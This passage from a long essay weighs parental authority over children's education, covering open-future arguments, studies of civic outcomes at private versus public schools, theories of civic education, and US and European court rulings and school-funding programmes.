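Bartholet's proposal would place the burden of proof on every home-schooling parent to reach those who isolate their children. Yearly examinations like the ones Mill suggested would catch missing skills with much less imposition on everyone else. They would be less effective at identifying a child who can recite other people's beliefs but has never met anyone who holds them, whereas a ban would at least send that child to school.

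### What no upbringing can keep open

Every upbringing closes some options. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day can't spend those hours on gymnastics. Millum uses this fact against Feinberg, who wrote in places as if children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. In one of Millum's examples, a mother called Shamina moves to another city for a better job. Her son's new school is adequate, but it has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She has closed off options for him, but hardly anyone would say she has violated his rights.

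In another example, a sect accepts only people it baptised as infants. A father called Graeme refuses to have his baby baptised, so she can never join. If keeping a child's future open were all that mattered, he would have wronged her, and parents would have to enrol their babies in every sect with such a rule.

Graeme's daughter probably won't miss much, but some kinds of belonging depend on an early start. A man can take up Amish farming at thirty, but he won't have grown up working beside his father or learned the community's ways before he could question them. Like Gutmann, LaFollette thinks children need somewhere to start from, and he expects a child whose parents teach her no convictions to be indifferent to the views she meets later. A childhood spent sampling ways of life could therefore leave her unable to be deeply at home in any of them.

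This is a good reason to let parents raise a child within their own faith, but a weaker one for keeping other faiths from her, because she can belong to one community and learn about others. Frieda Yoder had finished eight years of public school and still told the court that her religion was why she would not go on to high school. The Amish had a stronger case about the later years, because two years of full-time high school would have taken up the time in which they trained their teenagers, while an hour a week on other religions would not.

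Defenders of parents also point out that public schools steer children. The Amish described a high school that prized competition and worldly success, and many parents of high school students would recognise that description. UnHerd makes a similar complaint about Bartholet, who would restrict some people's teaching to produce tolerance of different viewpoints.

The complaint is fair, and it exposes a double standard. Hardly anyone insists that a lawyer's son spend a year on a farm in case he would rather be a farmer, although he may know as little about farming as Vernon Yutzy knew about the law. If an open future matters, it matters for the lawyer's son too. But a child whose parents and teachers encourage different ways of life at least learns that there is more than one. Under parental sovereignty, parents could make sure that the teachers encouraged the same way of life they did.

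### How much openness to require

Many philosophers who cite Feinberg ask for less than the most open future possible. Millum quotes Allen Buchanan and colleagues, who want children to have "a reasonable range" of opportunities and the skills to pursue them. Millum finds such claims plausible but objects that nothing in Feinberg's argument shows which opportunities to include. Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that any justified part of these claims can rest on the child's own interests or on other undisputed rights.

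The child's interests do seem to justify requiring a minimum of education. Parents of a six-year-old cannot know whether she will want their kind of life at twenty-five. Even among the Amish, some churches were losing a large share of their young people. A basic education protects the child who turns out not to fit, and it is only a small burden on the child who stays.

White's opinion suggests that the insurance should cover a child's ability to acquire academic skills later. He asked whether the Amish children would have that ability, which is a much easier question than how many careers a child ought to have open to her. By that test, reading, arithmetic and the language of the country come first, because an adult without them will find almost everything else harder to learn. Chemistry and a second foreign language can be learned later. The Amish parents probably pass, though White was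 right that it was close. A school fails if it teaches its pupils too little English to study or work outside their community.

The hypothetical parents do well on skills, since their daughter can read and do arithmetic. Leaving out the knowledge they object to is less serious than leaving her illiterate, because she could pick it up quickly as an adult. But she is unlikely to look for a way of life that nobody has described to her fairly, and a few lessons would be enough to introduce her to some. The case for those lessons is fairly modest, but like Gutmann's argument for a required minimum, it is enough to defeat parental sovereignty.

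A minimum of this sort does little to reduce what people lose by leaving. No law can make a mother welcome a daughter who has given up the family's faith, and a decent government would not try to. But it can offer evening classes and help with fees to people who start again as adults. The Yeshiva World's *CHUTZPAH*, a fiercely partisan article from late 2026, claims that rules proposed by New York's education department would shut many yeshiva graduates out of state tuition aid. If that is accurate, the rules would make it harder for some young people to fill the gaps in their schooling that the state has complained about for years.

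## Whether schools chosen by parents fail to educate citizens

A narrow education can harm a child who later wants a different life, and Gutmann thinks it also harms the child's fellow citizens. She calls public schooling "the primary means by which citizens can morally educate future citizens", which implies that schools that answer mainly to parents will do this less well.

Researchers can check whether pupils at schools chosen by parents know less about government, tolerate opponents less, take less part in public life or meet fewer people unlike themselves, but not whether these schools produce bad citizens in general.

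### Private and public schools compared

Most of the evidence comes from comparing private schools, which parents have usually chosen, with public ones. *The Public Purposes of Private Education* (Shakeel, Wolf and colleagues, 2024) combined 57 such studies, 46 of them from the United States. Of the studies' 531 results, 168 favoured private schools, 43 favoured public schools and 320 showed no clear difference.

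To combine results from different tests and surveys, the researchers expressed each result in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average.

| Outcome | Average private school advantage, in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Political tolerance | 0.120 | Yes |
| Political knowledge and skills | 0.121 | Yes |
| Volunteering and community ties | 0.043 | Only by a lenient test |
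| Political participation | 0.033 | No |
| All outcomes together | 0.055 | Yes |

An advantage of 0.055 is small. Among a hundred pupils ranked by civic score, it would move a pupil in the middle up about two places. Governing's *How Private Schools Improve Civic Education* calls the difference slight, but reports Wolf's view that it is roughly half the gain from something like individual tutoring. The comparison is surprising because the paper he co-wrote says the researchers could not compare their results with a known benchmark for civics teaching.

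Shakeel and his four co-authors have ties to the school choice movement. He directs the E. G. West Centre for Education Policy at the University of Buckingham, and they belong to the Department of Education Reform at the University of Arkansas, which also houses a project that evaluates voucher programmes. The Walton Family Foundation, a long-standing supporter of school choice, helped pay for the work. The five also write that they found the case for private schooling more persuasive before they tested it. None of this makes their figures wrong, and they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported several results that weaken their case.

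For example, the advantage averages 0.254 in results from before 1998 and only 0.036 in later ones. Shakeel and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the earlier results, so researchers were probably more likely to publish findings that favoured private schools. The advantage is also much smaller in peer-reviewed articles (0.027) than in other publications (0.114). They suggest that journal editors may have favoured studies that contradicted the early enthusiasm, though they admit that they have no data on this. Reviewers may instead have rejected weaker studies, but the gap remained after adjustment for study quality.

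The most serious weakness is that families choose their schools. Parents who pay for a private school may also talk about politics at supper, and their children would then score well at any school. Wolf's *Summary of Research Findings Regarding the Effects of Private School Choice Programs* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025) describes the civic evidence as "mostly observational studies". Only seven of the 40 datasets behind the 2024 paper came from experiments or close substitutes. The average advantage in those seven is 0.019, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

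In the PR Newswire press release *New Study Finds Private Schools Are More Effective at Boosting Key Civic*, Shakeel says that private schooling "does not threaten democracy" and may strengthen it. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well for the average private school, but it supports the second much less.

### Knowledge of government

Private school pupils score a little higher than public school pupils on quizzes about topics like the branches of government and how a bill becomes a law, which is evidence against the charge that they know less about government. Public schools may not be a demanding comparison, though, since only 22 per cent of American eighth-graders reached the proficient level in a national civics test in 2022.

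We can also learn little from an average about a school that doesn't teach civics. The invented parents' daughter would not have been taught what she needed to answer the question about how a bill becomes a law, however well pupils at other private schools had done.

### Tolerance, at school and at home

Researchers usually measure political tolerance by asking people which political group they like least and what rights they would allow its members. A woman who dislikes atheists counts as tolerant if she would still let them hold a public meeting.

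Religious schools are the hardest case for defenders of private schooling, and Shakeel and colleagues examined them separately. They calculate that pupils at religious schools are about as tolerant as public school pupils, with a difference of 0.003. But they seem to have added only two of the four numbers in their model. Adding all four gives religious schools an advantage of about 0.08, a little under half that of secular private schools. Neither figure is evidence that religious schools make their pupils less tolerant on average.

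Their paper leaves out home-schooled children, whom critics often suspect of being the most sheltered. Cheng (2014), in *Does Homeschooling or Private Schooling Promote Political Intolerance?*, tested this suspicion at an evangelical Christian university in the western United States. He gave 304 students a standard tolerance questionnaire and asked where they had gone to school. Students with more years of private schooling were no more or less tolerant than those with more years of public schooling, while students with more years of home schooling were more tolerant.

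ICHER, an American research centre on home education, calls the design ingenious. It allows a comparison among young people with broadly similar religious backgrounds, but all of them had got into a university and chosen an evangelical one. The sample therefore excludes people whose parents taught them too little to apply, or made them too suspicious of outsiders to want to. Cheng also did not know why the parents had chosen to teach at home, which matters because parents avoiding a bad local school may raise their children quite differently from parents avoiding their neighbours' beliefs.

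Tolerance is only part of what Gutmann expects of citizens. She wants them to take each other's beliefs seriously as well as leave each other alone, and someone who defends an atheist's right to speak may still refuse to listen.

*Diverse Outcomes for a Diverse Population*, which the think tank Cardus published in February 2025, uses its newer survey of a nationally representative sample of American high school graduates aged 24 to 39. Cardus says that results for home-schooled adults vary, including on civic matters, and do not fit the usual stereotypes. NHERI's *Adults Who Were Homeschooled Striking Results*, a summary by advocates of home schooling, reports that adults who had learned at home for many years were more likely than any other group to have volunteered, but less likely than people who had never learned at home to have volunteered for a non-religious social service organisation.

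The second finding is relevant to the worry about separate communities, but it doesn't show that these adults help only members of their own, since a church food bank may feed anyone who comes in. The survey also leaves out people who never finished high school, who are the most likely to have been taught too little.

### A lottery that tracked later voting

A lottery can separate the effect of a school from the effect of the family that chose it. In 1997, a foundation set up by private donors in New York City offered low-income families scholarships of up to $1,400 a year for three years, for use at any private school in the city. More than 20,000 children applied for fewer than 1,500 scholarships, so the foundation chose the recipients by lottery. Winners and losers had all wanted a private school, and only chance separated the two groups at the start.

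Carlson, Chingos and Campbell (2016), in *The Effect of Private School Vouchers on Political Participation*, followed about 2,600 of these children into adulthood. The researchers had a data firm look for them in official voter records instead of asking them whether they voted. Winning a scholarship made no significant difference to whether they registered or to whether they voted in 2008, 2010 or 2012. Every estimated difference was below two percentage points.

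The study could have missed a modest effect. Its results are compatible with a gain or loss of up to 3.5 points in the share who voted in at least one of the three elections. Nearly a quarter of the winners never attended a private school in the first three years, so attending one could have a somewhat larger effect than winning.

Both winners and losers voted at low rates. In 2012, when all of them were old enough to vote, only about a fifth of the losers did, compared with nearly 60 per cent of people nationally. The researchers counted doubtful matches in the records as non-voters, which lowers the figure, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The choice between a private and a public school seems to have had little to do with these young New Yorkers' low turnout.

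Surveys can show better civic outcomes than records do. Voucher pupils in Milwaukee were 11 percentage points more likely than public school pupils to say that they would vote. Education Next's *Educational Freedom Isn't a Threat to Democracy* reports no such difference in whether they actually voted between the ages of 19 and 26. The article suggests that the pupils may have learned what answer people expected of them, or that the school's influence had worn off. Much of the evidence on tolerance and volunteering is also self-reported, so it deserves the same caution.

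Carlson, Chingos and Campbell conclude in *Private Schools Equally Good at Fostering Civic Participation* that the research does not support the claim that either public or private schools produce better-prepared citizens. That seems a fair summary of the evidence on voting.

### Who shares a classroom

Pupils might be tolerant and well informed and still spend their school years among people just like themselves. Gutmann feared that unconstrained vouchers would lead to this kind of segregation. In the same 1993 article, she was equally critical of European countries that pay religious groups to run schools on their own terms, calling this "a recipe for perpetuating rather than ameliorating existing religious and ethnic hostilities". She gives no figures to support that claim.

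Defenders of choice reply that public schools are often segregated already. Carlson and colleagues describe the argument that assigning children to schools by address reproduces housing segregation in the schools.

Both sides could be right, because choice may mix children in one town and separate them in another. Suppose a town's Catholic and Protestant children live on opposite banks of a river. If every child must go to the nearest school, they will never share a classroom. If parents may choose, a few will send their children across the bridge for a better science teacher. In a second town, where the same families live next door to each other, assignment by address mixes the children, and choice lets their parents separate them.

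National systems like those of Chile and Sweden, where public money also pays for places at private schools, offer choice on a far larger scale than a city lottery. But a rise in segregation after a reform would not prove that choice had caused it, since neighbourhoods may have become more segregated over the same years. A better test compares schools' actual mix of pupils with the mix they would have if every child went to the nearest school.

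The studies of civic outcomes can't settle whether parental choice segregates pupils. Shakeel and colleagues include one study from Sweden and two with data from Chile, but they pool differences between private and public pupils in things like tolerance and voting. The averages are reassuring, but they don't measure how separate the two groups have become. The case of the invented parents hardly needs testing, because a school for one small religious community will introduce their daughter to very few people from outside it.

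### Why these studies test choice and not sovereignty

Most of the schools in these comparisons already operate under public rules, and Shakeel and colleagues had no data on how those rules varied. In the New York lottery, for example, private schools already had to satisfy the state's "substantially equivalent" rule. Officials may have enforced it loosely, but the lottery still compared two kinds of school that were supposed to meet the same standard. The result is encouraging for Friedman's 1955 proposal, in which parents choose among approved schools, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if schools needed no approval.

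Averages can also hide the schools that worry Gutmann most. Suppose 95 of every hundred private schools raised their pupils' civic scores by 0.1 standard deviations, while the other five lowered them by 0.8. The average gain would be 0.055, exactly what the 2024 paper found, even though a few schools did great harm. A required minimum targets those few and need not burden the rest much if they already meet it.

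Home schooling in the states that regulate it least is the closest thing to parental sovereignty in the United States. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that nearly a quarter of states do not even require parents to notify their school district that they are home schooling, and that no system tracks home schooling nationally. Researchers therefore have no complete list to sample from, and the families under the least supervision are among the hardest to study.

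Parents who do take part may not be typical of parents. The America First Policy Institute also reports that home-schooling parents are more likely than others to value civic and religious engagement for their children. If so, a home-schooled woman who volunteers every weekend may do so more because of her parents' example than because she was taught at home. Her volunteering does not show what less public-spirited parents would do with the same freedom.

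### Whether a state may teach loyalty to itself

The studies treat tolerance and commitment to democratic rules as good things for a school to teach. Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, asks whether a government is entitled to teach them. He explains that liberals think even a just government needs the free consent of its citizens, and that consent the government has manufactured does not count. If a government put a "loyalty drug" in the water supply, to use his example, everybody would support it, but their support would not be evidence that it deserved any. A school may also manufacture consent, more slowly, if it trains children to love their country's institutions before they can judge them.

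Galston is one of his main targets. Although Galston strongly defends parents against officials, he thinks the state may teach the virtues that keep it stable, including loyalty, and he doubts that many people would come to them by reasoning. He wants schools to teach "a nobler, moralizing history" with a "pantheon of heroes", even though he expects careful research to support a more complicated story.

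Brighouse objects that people cannot give informed consent to institutions about which their teachers have misled them. He also thinks misleading students is risky, because anyone who later reads better history may come to despise the institutions, or the fellow citizens who still believe the school version. He expects loyalty to be more likely to last through a crisis if people have reached it by informed reflection.

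Brighouse is gentler with Gutmann, who wants pupils to learn to reason critically. She argues that children must come to find bigotry repellent before they can appreciate the reasons against it. Brighouse accepts that small children have to acquire some values before they can examine any. But he objects that Gutmann's pupils learn to question demands that threaten democratic ideals without being encouraged to question the ideals themselves. He would permit civic education only if it has children scrutinize the values it teaches.

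Under this condition, a teacher could tell her class that every adult should have a vote. But when her pupils were old enough, she would also have to give them the best arguments against universal suffrage and accept that one or two might be persuaded. The condition seems right, and it poses little risk to a democracy that can defend itself. It would be hard to enforce, though, because an inspector observing the class could easily mistake a ritual invitation to disagree for a real one.

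Believers in parental sovereignty can use the argument against patriotic instruction, but Brighouse's remedy is more critical discussion, which many devout parents would like even less. He treats control over a child's upbringing as a separate question and concludes that the state must take some steps to ensure that children have the opportunity to become autonomous. His worry hardly applies to a plain account of how laws are made, since a child can learn how a parliament works without coming to approve of it.

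### Murphy's case against civic schooling

The political theorist James Murphy argues in *Against Civic Schooling* that public schools should not try to teach civic virtue. He begins with the lessons that Americans wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A national association of social studies teachers offered "My Name is Osama", a story about an Iraqi-American boy whose classmates taunt him for his name and customs. Conservatives responded with lessons on the heroism of the rescuers and love of the United States. Both sides assumed that schools should shape students' attitudes, though they disagreed about which ones.

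Murphy distinguishes three things that people lump together as civic education. Civic knowledge is understanding facts and ideas about public life, such as how a government works. Civic skills are the ability to use that knowledge, as in a debate or a petition. Civic virtue adds the right motives, such as a conscientious concern for the common good. He agrees that civic education should aim at virtue, because a well-informed and skilful politician can still be corrupt. But he points out that most civic education has always happened outside school, and he thinks schools are very bad at instilling the motives that virtue requires.

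Murphy also thinks schools do damage by trying to teach civic virtues. A teacher who wants history to inspire her pupils will be tempted to leave out whatever doesn't, though the purpose of a school is to foster a love of genuine knowledge. Families of every outlook pay for public schools, and each trusts the others not to use them to promote a creed. In the nineteenth century, the reformer Horace Mann gave American public schools a non-denominational Protestantism meant to suit everyone, but it did not suit the Catholics and Jews who arrived from the 1840s onwards. Murphy expects today's supposedly neutral civic virtues to divide people in the same way.

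The same lessons can be both useless and harmful. A term of heroic stories could fail to make a boy patriotic and still leave him with a false idea of the past.

The small differences between private and public schools could mean that schools have little influence over what kind of citizens people become, or that both kinds of school have a large and similar influence. To find out which, researchers would have to compare pupils who had civic lessons with similar pupils who had none, whichever kind of school they attended.

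Murphy's distinction between knowledge and virtue is useful, though a school can't always keep the two separate. A legislature might require lessons on other religions because it hopes pupils will come to respect their neighbours. That aim concerns virtue, but the lessons themselves teach only knowledge. Murphy could accept them as long as nobody distorted the facts to produce the respect. He even thinks that people who know more about politics tend to become more public-spirited. His argument is about public schools, so it does not settle what a private school must teach. Still, although he opposes Gutmann's approach, he would be content for a school to teach both subjects that the hypothetical parents want to leave out.

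### What ordinary civics lessons achieve

Gutmann concedes in her 1993 article that conventional civics and history courses in American schools have little effect on pupils' political knowledge, interest in politics or tolerance. In *Democratic Education* she had already accused public schools of using "some of the most intellectually deadening methods of teaching American history and civics".

She blames both the aim and the methods of these courses. She wants more lessons like the Brooklyn class on Hiroshima, and cares more that pupils learn to reason together than that they gain knowledge or come to trust the government.

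This answers the studies of ordinary courses, but it somewhat weakens Gutmann's case against parents. If a conventional civics course achieves little, parents who keep their daughter out of one deprive her and everyone else of little. Gutmann has to base her case on a better kind of lesson, which many public schools may not offer either.

She may also have been too pessimistic about ordinary teaching. Carlson and colleagues cite later research linking formal civics instruction, a school's civic culture, and the diversity and climate of its classrooms to civic outcomes such as knowledge, political discussion and voting. However, schools with lively classrooms may differ from others in many ways that also affect these outcomes.

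Researchers have studied voting and volunteering more than the ability Gutmann values most. The closest outcome in the 2024 paper is political skills, such as writing a persuasive letter or giving a speech, but a person can give an excellent speech without listening to anybody. The results for political skills also came from only two data sets.

A school district could test Gutmann's method fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign some classes to a year of deliberative lessons, then have pupils from different classes discuss a question on which they disagree. Judges who did not know which lessons each pupil had taken could score how well the pupils answered each other's reasons. A good result would let Gutmann offer objecting parents something better than the civics course she has already dismissed, but it would not prove that the state may impose the lessons on them.

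## How much authority law and school funding now give parents

Courts and legislatures have been deciding for more than a century whether a state may impose a lesson on unwilling parents. In the United States, their recent decisions have mostly favoured parents. But the law gives parents several different powers, and few of these give them the final say over a child's schooling.

One way to rank these powers is by how much each demands of other people.

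| Power | What it demands of others | Is it a final say over one's own child? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving public schools | Officials must let the child go | Only if no public standard applies at the new school or at home |
| Being informed | Staff must tell parents what they know | No, because knowing about a decision is not the same as making it |
| Opting out of lessons | The school must excuse the child and look after her meanwhile | Yes, but only for those lessons |
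| Receiving public money to leave | Taxpayers must pay | No, though it makes leaving affordable |
| Deciding what other people's children learn | Other families must put up with the decision | It goes beyond one's own child |

### Leaving public schools

In 1919 Nebraska forbade all schools, including private ones, to teach foreign languages to children who had not passed the eighth grade. A court convicted Robert Meyer, a teacher at a Lutheran school, of teaching a ten-year-old to read German. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment includes the freedom to bring up children. Justice James McReynolds mentioned Plato's plan to have the state raise children in common, which is Gutmann's model for the family state, and wrote that American institutions rest on wholly different ideas.

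In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that made nearly all children between eight and sixteen attend public schools. The Court held that the law unreasonably interfered with parents' liberty, and Justice McReynolds wrote that a child is not "the mere creature of the State". According to Justice Clarence Thomas's concurring opinion in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), Oregon's lawyers had argued that states had to be able to Americanise immigrants, and warned that "bolshevists, syndicalists and communists" might otherwise educate many future citizens.

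Defenders of parental authority often quote that line, but McReynolds also wrote that nobody had questioned the state's power to inspect schools, to make every child attend one, or to require "certain studies plainly essential to good citizenship". *Meyer* and *Pierce* therefore protect a parent's choice of school but still allow the state to regulate schools. The hypothetical parents may send their daughter to a school of their own faith, and their state may still require that school to teach how laws are made. *Yoder* later made a narrow exception for the Amish.

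### Germany's ban on home schooling

Every American state lets parents teach their children at home, while Germany, with rare exceptions, does not. The German constitution calls raising children "the natural right of parents", much as the Irish one does, but it also places the entire school system under state supervision. German parents must send their children to school, though they may choose an approved private one.

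The Konrads, a devout Christian couple, were one of two families to challenge Germany's compulsory school attendance at the European Court of Human Rights. They wanted to teach their children at home, partly because they objected to sex education and to stories about witches. In 2006 the court ruled their complaint inadmissible. It accepted the German courts' view that society has an interest in integrating minorities and preventing "parallel societies", and noted that the parents could still teach their faith outside school hours.

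The Wunderlichs had refused for years to send their four children to school, and in 2013 officials took the children from their home in Hesse for about three weeks. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had not violated the family's rights. A later assessment found nothing alarming about what the children knew, but the judges reasoned that officials did not have that information when they acted.

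The worry about parallel societies resembles Gutmann's argument for mutual respect, but she never proposed anything as sweeping as a ban on home schooling. A ban affects even parents who would willingly teach everything the state requires, and taking children from home for three weeks is a severe way to check what they have learned. The rulings allow European countries to impose a ban but do not require one, and Germany's neighbors Austria and Denmark permit home schooling.

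Critics of the ban often cite Article 26(3) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives parents "a prior right to choose the kind of education" their children receive. "Prior" has the same ambiguity as "primary". It puts the parents' choice ahead of the government's without settling whether a government may set a minimum. The rest of the article suggests that a government may, since it makes elementary education compulsory and requires education to promote tolerance among racial and religious groups. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the United Nations covenant that later made the right binding also made it subject to minimum standards.

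German officials can reply that parents may still choose among kinds of school, but that will do little to satisfy a family that wants to teach its children at home.

### Why exposure decided *Mozert*

Neither *Meyer* nor *Pierce* helps parents who want to keep a child in public school but object to part of what it teaches. In *Mozert v. Hawkins*, a federal trial judge let Tennessee parents in that position take their children out of the reading lessons and teach them reading at home. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1987.

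Chief Judge Pierce Lively pointed out that the school required pupils to read and discuss the stories, but not to profess a belief or do anything their religion forbade. In his view, exposing a child to an idea does not burden her religion. He also had a practical reason to draw the line there, because the parents objected to so much. As Justice Sonia Sotomayor notes in her dissent in *Mahmoud*, they objected to passages about women who had succeeded outside the home, lessons on evolution, and encouragement to use the imagination beyond the limits of scripture. No ordinary set of reading textbooks could have avoided all of these.

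Lively's rule is clear, but it hardly addresses the complaint Ebels-Duggan finds in the case, which was about the school readers' even-handedness, not exposure. A school can teach a small child a great deal about what to admire without asking her to profess anything.

### Religious opt-outs after *Mahmoud*

In 2022 Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English lessons. In one of them, *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl worries that her favourite uncle will have less time for her once he marries his boyfriend. At first the school board told parents when teachers would use the books and let children opt out of those lessons. It ended both practices in 2023, saying the growing number of requests was disrupting classes. Muslim and Christian parents sued to get the opt-outs back.

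Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the parents. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the question is whether instruction would "substantially interfere" with a child's religious development, and that calling the instruction exposure does not settle the matter. Judges should consider the parents' beliefs, the child's age, and whether the school presents its material neutrally or pressures pupils to conform. If the interference is serious enough, the school must show that refusing an opt-out is necessary for an interest of the highest order. The school board could not show this, partly because it already excused children from its unit on family life and sexuality.

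Alito relied on *Yoder*, in which Burger doubted that many other groups could match the Amish parents' case. Alito read that doubt as applying only to parents who want to end conventional schooling altogether, and he treated the rest of the decision as a general principle.

Justices Alito and Sotomayor read the board's plans very differently. Alito quoted guidance that if a child says someone born a girl can't be a boy, the teacher should reply, "That comment is hurtful." Sotomayor quoted other guidance, in which the teacher says that not everyone shares the child's religious view and that people can respect each other without agreeing. She also noted that board policy forbade asking pupils to change how they felt.

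Both passages are genuine, and they describe different kinds of lesson. Telling a six-year-old that her parents' beliefs are hurtful goes well beyond exposure. Reading her a story about a happy wedding is a much weaker case, but the Court's order covers both, along with "any other similar book".

Defenders of the board suggested that unhappy parents could use private schools or teach at home. Alito answered that Maryland compels attendance and taxes everyone for public schools, while many private elementary schools in the county charge $10,000 or more a year. His answer is persuasive for families who can't pay, and it also means that the right to leave, which *Pierce* protects, had been of rather little use to them.

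*Mahmoud* gives parents the final say over some lessons, but only if their objection is religious and a judge finds the interference substantial. Parental sovereignty would require neither. If the invented parents used a public school, they might not be able to withdraw their daughter from a plain account of other religions, because neutral teaching counts in the school's favour. They would probably have a weaker case against a lesson on how laws are made, unless they could explain which part of their faith it threatened. Some states go further, and Alito mentioned that Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Arizona already permit broad opt-outs.

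### How an opt-out affects other children

Alito insisted that an opt-out gives parents "no substantive control over the curriculum itself". Sotomayor replied that in practice it will give them that control. More than 370 religious groups have members in the United States, and she thinks schools that can't afford to track every objection, or to fight lawsuits over them, will drop whatever might prompt an objection. In her view, the ruling gives some parents "the right to veto curricular choices" for everyone.

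Alito is right that the parents wanted to decide only for their own children and leave the books on the shelf. Sotomayor criticised them for suing instead of using the county's procedure for challenging a book's appropriateness, but a parent who wins under that procedure could take the book away from other people's children, which is a much stronger power than an opt-out.

Her prediction about schools may still be correct. A teacher can easily send three pupils to the library during one story. But if ten families object to ten different stories, the teacher will probably look for stories nobody objects to, and those parents will have chosen for other people's children without meaning to. Researchers could check this by comparing districts' reading lists before and after June 2025, ideally including districts in states that already had broad opt-outs, where the ruling should have changed less.

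### What *Mirabelli* decided

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026) concerned California policies that allowed schools to tell parents their child was living as another gender at school only if the child agreed. After their daughter attempted suicide, one couple learned from a doctor that she had been presenting as a boy at school. A district court ruled for the parents who objected to the policies, but an appeals court suspended its order while the state appealed. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court put the order back into force for those parents but refused to do so for teachers who objected to taking part.

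The majority opinion is unsigned, and Walsh (2026), in *Supreme Court Backs Parents in School Gender Disclosure Fight*, describes the vote as an "apparent" 6–3. The majority reasoned that religious parents were likely to win because helping a child to change gender without her parents' consent intrudes further on their religion than the Maryland storybooks did. Unlike *Mahmoud*, the decision also protects parents with no religious objection. The majority based these parents' claim on *Meyer*, *Pierce* and a 1979 case about children's mental health care, writing that parents, "not the State", have "primary authority" over children's upbringing and education.

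"Primary" in that sentence does not mean "final", so the sentence does not establish parental sovereignty, though it sounds as if it does. The majority cites pages 534 and 535 of *Pierce* to support it. On page 534, McReynolds acknowledges the state's power to require studies essential to citizenship, and *Mirabelli* does not withdraw that power.

The order requires schools both to inform parents and to follow their directions about a child's name and pronouns. The U.S. Supreme Court majority added that the state may still protect children from unfit parents by enforcing its child abuse laws, which is nearly the exception that believers in parental sovereignty allow. For now, objecting parents in California have something close to sovereignty over how school staff address their child, though not over what staff teach the child.

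Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by two colleagues, stressed that the ruling is preliminary and that the parents still have to defend their victory on appeal. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought few officials would read it as preliminary. Kagan objected mainly to the procedure, since the Court had acted within weeks and without oral argument, and did not claim that the parents should lose. She had "no doubt that parents have rights" over their children's lives, and conceded that California might have violated the Constitution by withholding such important information from all parents.

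### What has followed

Kagan had suggested that the Court instead hear *Foote v. Ludlow*, a Massachusetts case that she called "a carbon copy" in critical respects. According to Metro Weekly's *Supreme Court Leaves Trans-Affirming School Policies Intact* (2026), the justices declined to hear it without giving a reason. That left in place the lower courts' ruling against the parents, which held that using a pupil's chosen name and pronouns is not medical treatment. The Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it, but for now parents' rights on this question depend partly on where they live.

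Elsewhere, *Mirabelli* has helped parents. *CA can't force schools to keep parents in dark about kids' gender* (Bilyk, 2026) reported in June that California could no longer enforce a state law against telling parents about their children's gender. The same month, a federal appeals court revived a New York mother's lawsuit over her daughter's school. *Federal Appeals Court Revives Mother's Lawsuit Over School's Secret Sex Transition* (Coleman, 2026) quotes a concession that *Mirabelli* "at least partially undermines the district court's reasoning" and says that even the school district agreed.

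So Kagan seems to have been right that a preliminary order would carry considerable weight. The two sides' lawyers still describe the order differently. ACLU of Southern California's *Mirabelli SCOTUS Per Curiam Opinion FAQ* emphasises that the order did not finally resolve the case, while the Thomas More Society's *Here Are 7 Key Quotes from the U.S. Supreme Court* (2026) calls it the most significant parental rights ruling "in a generation".

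### Public money and its conditions

Courts have given parents more power to refuse what public schools teach, and state legislatures have made it cheaper to leave those schools. An education savings account holds public money that parents may spend on tuition, tutoring, books and other approved expenses. In 2022 Arizona became the first state to offer one to every school-age child, and more than a dozen states now offer vouchers, accounts or similar help to all or nearly all families.

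In the 2024–25 school year, well over a million American children used such programmes, including tax-credit scholarships, while more than 47 million attended public schools. Florida had about half a million children in the programmes and Indiana about 76,000. Arizona's accounts had nearly 90,000 users by mid-2025.

Texas has set aside $1 billion for accounts that start in the 2026–27 school year. At roughly $10,000 a child, that would pay for about 100,000 children, or fewer than one in fifty of the state's public school pupils. From January 2027, a federal tax credit will refund up to $1,700 that a taxpayer gives to a scholarship organisation, in states that opt in.

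These figures overstate how many families left public schools because of the money. When Arizona opened its accounts to everyone, the state education department found that about three-quarters of the early applicants had no record in the state's public schools, so the money mostly paid for a decision those families had already made.

States attach very different conditions to the money. Indiana requires schools that accept vouchers to give the state's tests and teach citizenship, which makes its programme fairly close to Friedman's original plan. Florida requires pupils in most grades at participating private schools to take a standardised test, and Texas requires private schools to be accredited. Arizona requires little more than a signed contract in which parents agree to provide an education in reading, grammar, mathematics, science and social studies.

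The hypothetical parents could probably accept Arizona's contract. Its "social studies" requirement might seem to cover how laws are made, but no state exam would check whether their daughter had learned it. They would have public money and nearly full control over her education, which is close to what Friedman favoured late in life. In Indiana, they would have to accept lessons on citizenship or pay for her schooling themselves.

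Funding conditions can also cover admissions. Colorado gives families up to about $6,000 for a preschool of their choice, but participating schools may not reject a child because of the child's or family's sexual orientation or gender identity. Catholic preschools have challenged that rule in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, which *K-12 cases to watch during the Supreme Court's 2026-27 term* (Modan, 2026) lists for argument on 3 November 2026. The schools' lawyer, Mark Rienzi, says in The Dialog's *Religious liberty, guns and the environmental expected to be heard* (2026) that the state's definition of a universal programme leaves out every Catholic school.

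Either outcome of the Colorado case could limit some parents' choice of school. If the preschools lose, some Catholic families can't use the public money at the school they want. If the preschools win, a child with two mothers may be unable to use it at the nearest school because the school has refused her. The case resembles *Pierce* less than it first appears to, because Catholic parents in Colorado are already free to choose these schools and the dispute is over the terms on which taxpayers must help.

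Voters can refuse to fund school choice. In November 2024, voters in Colorado, Kentucky and Nebraska sided against its supporters on ballot measures. Parents with a right to leave public schools keep that right whoever wins an election, but in most states the public can still withdraw the money that helps them leave.

### A natural right restored or a child's right ignored

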